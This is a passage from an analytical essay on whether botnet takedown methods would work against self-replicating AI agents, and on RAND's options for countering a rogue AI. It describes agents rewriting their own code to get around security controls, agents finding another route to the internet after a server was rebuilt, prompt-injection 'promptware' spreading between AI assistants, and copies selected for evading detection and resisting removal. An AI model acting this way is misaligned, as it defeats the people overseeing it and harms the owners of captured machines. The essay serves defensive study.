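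It is still unknown whether this would happen fast enough. Conficker's decline took years, and its code couldn't adapt to what defenders did. Thousands of owners and hosting companies acting separately might be too slow against agents that can replicate within an hour. But far fewer machines can run a capable model than could run Conficker, and their owners have more reason to check what the machines are doing.

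Agents that avoid a company's control also give up capability, since no open-weight model in Palisade's trials came close to Opus 4.6. That gap may not last. If open-weight models keep improving, fewer attackers will have a reason to rely on an account that a company can close, and hardware and money will make up more of what defenders can still withhold.

A capable agent might combine several of these supplies, using stolen model keys while they worked, keeping an open-weight model on a captured machine, and renting a server when it had money. Defenders would then face the problem they had with Gameover ZeuS and Glassworm, where closing one channel left the others open. None of these studies has demonstrated an agent that switches between all three. Captured machines and rented servers have each worked separately in at least a limited test or a real attack, but Guan and colleagues mention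 stolen model keys only as a possibility.

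## Whether poisoning and sinkholes would work against agents

Peer-list poisoning and sinkholes both interfere with the messages that bots send one another, so their value against AI agents depends on whether the agents communicate. Agents that coordinate have to find one another and act on what other agents tell them, so defenders could attack them in much the same ways as a peer-to-peer botnet. The worm built by Guan and colleagues is an example. If agents share nothing, defenders have no messages to interfere with. The replicas in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* come close to this, because each had its own model and needed nothing from the others once the copying was finished.

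### Agents that work together

Guan and colleagues' worm relies on cooperation between its replicas. They reserve targets through a coordination service, share stolen passwords and, on weaker machines, use another replica's model. A new replica also learns from its parent which targets remain. Agents like these could therefore have both of the weaknesses that Rossow and colleagues identified in peer-to-peer botnets, the need to cooperate and the lack of authentication.

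In principle, a defender who joined such a network could use each of these services against it. False reservations might keep replicas away from machines they would otherwise attack, much as false entries hid the real ones in Storm. A planted password that worked only on a monitored decoy would reveal any replica that used it. The records of reservations and requests would also help defenders count the network's members.

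The closest equivalent of a sinkhole would be a defender's machine that answers requests meant for the model. A replica with no model of its own depends on those answers for its next step, so false answers could leave it idle. This wouldn't stop replicas that run the model themselves.

Guan and colleagues didn't test any of these countermeasures, and they withheld many details of the design to avoid helping criminals. Defenders watching the network could at least read the worm's communications, because they aren't encrypted. The researchers limited the prototype this way deliberately, and a criminal's worm might use encryption.

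False messages would probably do less harm where an agent can check them. A made-up password fails at the first login, and the worm's replicas can detect whether another replica has already taken over a machine. A false reservation is harder to check, because reservations are meant to keep other replicas away from the target. If the replicas lost all their shared services, machines that could be entered only with a password from elsewhere would be safer, but a replica with its own model could still attack the rest.

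### Orders written in plain language

Storm's bots would run a program sent by anyone who posed as a control machine. AI agents are vulnerable to a similar attack, called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. An assistant that summarises email, for example, might forward the whole inbox because a message contained an instruction to do so.

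Such text can also spread from one AI system to another. Guan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi with RAGworm, a piece of text that copied itself between AI email assistants. These assistants search stored messages for material to use in their replies, so an assistant could later retrieve a message containing the hijacking text and pass the text on in a message of its own. In 2026 Nassi, Schneier and Brodt described a wider class of such attacks, which they call promptware. In these attacks, hijacking text acts as malware and moves between applications, users, tools and the stored memory of AI systems.

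This work suggests that defenders could plant text in one agent and have it reach others. But the experiment targeted an email assistant, which exists to process messages from strangers, so it doesn't show how often the same approach would work on agents set to attack computers.

Text meant to hijack an agent is also less predictable than an unsigned order. The command that removed PlugX did the same thing on every computer, so the FBI could test it beforehand. A model may follow a sentence in one situation and ignore it in another, as the inconsistent refusals in Palisade's trials showed. An agent told to shut down might misread the instruction and damage the machine it was on, which it may fully control. Because the text's effect can change from one run to the next, using it would be hard to justify to the machine's owner.

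If hijacking text did work, replication might help spread it. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each agent gave the next a copy of the original prompt. Text that altered the prompt on one machine would presumably have reached every later replica.

### What a signature proves

Command signing would protect coordinating agents less well than it protected botnets, partly because a botnet's operator can keep the private key off the bots. Agents with no operator have to write and sign their own messages, so the means of signing must be available on the machines where they run. A defender who captured one of those machines might be able to sign messages that the other agents would accept.

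Even if nobody steals a key, a valid signature confirms only that the key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The message may still be false or unsafe to act on.

Agents that share what they find will pass on text from the machines they attack, and defenders can control some of those machines. Suppose agent A breaks into a decoy server and reads a file containing text written to hijack AI agents. It copies the text into its notes, signs them and sends them to agent B. The signature is valid because A did send the notes, but B's model now reads the hijacking text too. Botnets were less exposed to this because their operators wrote the orders, and the bots matched them against a fixed set of commands.

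### Agents that share nothing

Independent agents have no peer lists to crawl and no shared records to falsify. Palisade reports that a replica with its own copy of the weights has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. It doesn't contact anyone for orders, so a sinkhole has no such traffic to intercept.

If an internet provider diverted the agent's traffic, the agent might lose access to some targets but would still be running. It could try another route or attack a machine on its local network. Blocking all its connections would stop it spreading for as long as the block held, but defenders would first have to find the machine running the agent, and they would still have to remove the agent afterwards.

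Defenders could look for independent agents by setting up decoys, which are deliberately vulnerable machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any agent that copies itself onto other people's machines has to contact those machines first. Decoys would probably miss many more agents than sensors missed bots, because a decoy records only the agents that attack it, whereas bots passed a sensor's address on to one another. A decoy that appeared to have a powerful graphics processor might attract more agents, because Palisade expects them to have trouble finding suitable machines.

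| Technique | Peer-to-peer botnet | Agents that coordinate | Agents that share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | bots give out their peer lists | possible if defenders can read shared records | no lists to request |
| Sensors | bots pass on the sensor's address | possible if agents accept the sensor as a member | decoys detect only agents that attack them |
| Poisoning | replaces genuine peers | could plant false targets, passwords or instructions | no shared channel |
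| Sinkhole | leaves captured bots without orders | could idle replicas that lack their own model | agents keep running |

An agent may also be harder to remove than a bot once defenders have found it. On several occasions, Guan and colleagues' agents changed their own code to get around security controls on the machines they ran on. The researchers concluded that no protection inside a captured machine could be trusted, so they enforced their safety limits from outside the virtual machines. Defenders might similarly have to shut down or rebuild a machine instead of running a clean-up tool on it. That would usually require the owner's help or legal authority, such as the warrants the FBI obtained for PlugX.

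### Copying against removal

If defenders have to remove each agent separately, the equation used earlier for worms applies. With N for the number of agents running, b for the new copies each makes per day and d for the share that defenders remove per day, it becomes

dN/dt = (b − d)N

If b and d stay constant, a population that starts at N₀ grows or shrinks exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ e^((b − d)t)

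The following example is illustrative, and its rates don't come from any experiment. A population has 1,000 copies, with b = 0.10 and d = 0.05 a day. Defenders carry out a single sweep that removes 900 copies at once, and then both rates continue as before. The remaining 100 copies become 1,000 again after

t = ln(1,000 / 100) / (0.10 − 0.05) ≈ 46 days

Removing 990 copies would only double this to 92 days. A sweep could end the population permanently if it left just a few copies, since those might disappear by chance before they multiplied. In the simplest random version of the model, the probability that one survivor and all its descendants eventually die out is d/b, or one half. The probability that every line dies out is one in eight with three survivors and practically zero with 100.

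A sinkhole that captured 900 of 1,000 bots would have a more lasting effect. The captured bots would still be infected but idle, and the operator would have to make do with the other 100 or get new ones. Kelihos grew largely through infections its operator bought, so the captured bots weren't producing replacements. If defenders diverted the messages of 900 self-directed agents, all 900 could still copy themselves, and N would still be 1,000.

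Defenders could repeat the sweep. If they remove a fraction f of the copies every T days, the population shrinks over each cycle only if

f > 1 − e^(−(b − d)T)

With the rates in the example and a sweep every 30 days, f must be greater than about 0.78, so monthly sweeps that each removed 90 percent would work. The first would cut 1,000 copies to 100, which would grow to about 450 before the next sweep cut them to 45. If defenders could instead raise the daily removal rate from 0.05 to 0.15, the population would fall from 1,000 to 100 in 46 days without any sweeps.

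The model leaves out the limited supply of vulnerable machines. If there are K machines that could host an agent, and copying slows as they fill up, a better equation is

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The population then settles at K(1 − d/b), which is 1,000 copies with K = 2,000 and the same rates. After the sweep, the population would take about 88 days to grow from 100 to 900, twice as long as in the simple model. It would eventually return to 1,000 unless defenders also repaired the 900 machines they had cleaned, in which case K would fall to 1,100 and the population would settle at 550.

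The only growth curve available from a comparable experiment doesn't fit the simple equation well. Guan and colleagues report that their worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. Exponential growth would have sped up as the number of replicas increased. One possible reason why the worm's growth didn't is that all the replicas shared a pool of graphics processors, so computing power didn't increase in proportion to the number of replicas. In such a population, removing the machines that ran the model would matter much more than removing a large number of replicas.

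Both equations also hold b and d constant. In practice, defenders would find the most conspicuous agents first, and the agents might change their behaviour in response to the takedown.

### How quickly agents could respond

Botnet operators needed time to respond because a person had to notice the takedown, write an update and distribute it. The operators of Kelihos released a new version within hours in 2012, but defenders had already captured the bots. An AI agent could try something else as soon as a connection failed. That would be a serious problem for defenders, who often succeeded by finishing before the operator could react.

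No one knows how much faster agents would be, because neither Guan and colleagues nor Palisade tested their agents against anyone trying to remove them. The nearest real case is OpenAI's July 2026 tests, in which agents found another way onto the internet within two days after the company rebuilt the server they had misused. But the tests had been restarted in between, so this doesn't measure how quickly agents that survived a takedown would respond.

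There are also reasons to expect a slower response. An agent might take a long time to find a solution, as Guan and colleagues' worm often did when it attacked a machine. Spreading the solution could also take longer. The operators of Gameover ZeuS could update nearly all their bots within 24 hours by sending one file through the peer network. Independent agents would each have to find their own solution, and coordinating agents could share one only through a channel that defenders might already be poisoning. A single agent might therefore respond much faster than a botnet operator while the population as a whole responded more slowly.

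A population of agents could also become harder to remove without any agent planning it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that copies better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference would outcompete the others. They conclude that shutting down servers would stop working once an AI could replicate reliably.

The first part of the argument is plausible if the agents differ in ways their copies inherit. Each sweep would then leave behind the agents that were hardest to find, so the next sweep would probably remove a smaller share. In the monthly example, the population would start growing again if that share fell from 90 percent to below 78 percent. But the conclusion goes too far, because shutting down a server still removes the agents on it. The outcome depends on whether defenders can find and shut down servers faster than new copies appear. Grey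 and Segerie give no measurements of either rate.

### Flaws that all the copies share

Copying an agent also copies its weaknesses. If every replica has the same weights and prompt, text that hijacks one may well hijack many others. Similarly, registering one domain name stopped most copies of WannaCry because they all contained the same check. Defenders who captured an agent with an open-weight model could also study it on their own hardware without alerting the other replicas.

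Copies of the same model can be installed differently, though, as Palisade's replicas were. Defenders are therefore more likely to find a shared flaw in the weights or the prompt than in how the replicas are installed.

Agents that rewrite themselves may lose a shared flaw. Guan and colleagues observed agents rewriting the program around the model. Such changes could remove a flaw in that program from some replicas and leave it in others, but they wouldn't remove a flaw in the weights. Defenders would therefore be most likely to find a flaw shared by every copy if they looked early, before the copies had changed much.

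Defenders would also need a way to exploit the flaw. If the agents coordinate, a single message might reach all of them. If they work independently, a shared flaw would make each removal easier, but defenders would still have to reach the agents one by one, by putting hijacking text where each was likely to read it, such as on decoy servers.

### Proposals for stopping a dispersed AI

Guan and colleagues mostly recommend established security measures. Companies could divide their networks into small sections, so that an agent on one machine can reach only a few others, and require authentication for every request. They could also use AI to find their own weaknesses and fix them sooner. In the model, these measures reduce b and K, while better detection increases d. The researchers didn't test how much the measures would slow the worm, and acknowledge that many organisations already take too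 long to install patches.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers much more drastic measures. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He covers only measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

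| Measure | Intended effect | Cost or danger | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuclear explosions in space | damage computers and power supplies | widespread damage to infrastructure, possible nuclear retaliation | buildings may shield the computers |
| shutting down the internet | stop the AI spreading and coordinating | severe disruption to essential services | the AI may find other routes |
| "digital vermin" | use up the computing power the AI needs | the programs may be hard to stop afterwards | the AI may defeat them |
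| "hunter/killer" AI | find the rogue AI and remove it | people may lose control of this AI too | an AI with enough restrictions may be too weak |

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field above 75 percent of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. Vermeer concludes that using such explosions may not be viable.

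Shutting down the internet resembles partitioning a botnet, on a much larger scale. One way is to target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States, which might make this more practical than the other approaches. But other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer doubts this would stop a capable AI.

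A shutdown wouldn't remove any agents either. In the illustrative model, even a shutdown that stopped all copying would have to last 46 days for the population to fall from 1,000 to 100, assuming defenders kept removing 5 percent a day. Defenders would probably remove fewer, because they would have to coordinate without the internet.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, although they are still highly speculative. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Ideally they would have a built-in way to shut them down, but the rogue AI might use it to disable them. A hunter/killer AI would remove the rogue AI directly. It could run on dedicated data centres, while the rogue AI would have to capture machines. This advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter/killer AI under control.

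Both tools would have to break into computers and spread by themselves, so the objections to the self-spreading clean-up programs that researchers debated after Storm also apply to them. Vermeer says digital vermin would also need to be able to modify themselves, and that ability would increase the risk.

Vermeer concludes that none of the measures he examined is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, so his analysis doesn't show that a dispersed AI would be unstoppable. He expects these local measures to be important parts of a response, and they are closer to what defenders did against botnets.

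Governments would also have to establish who or what was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to attribute the attack correctly, because the attribution would shape how other countries responded. Attribution can be slow even for the company running the agents, as it was for OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.
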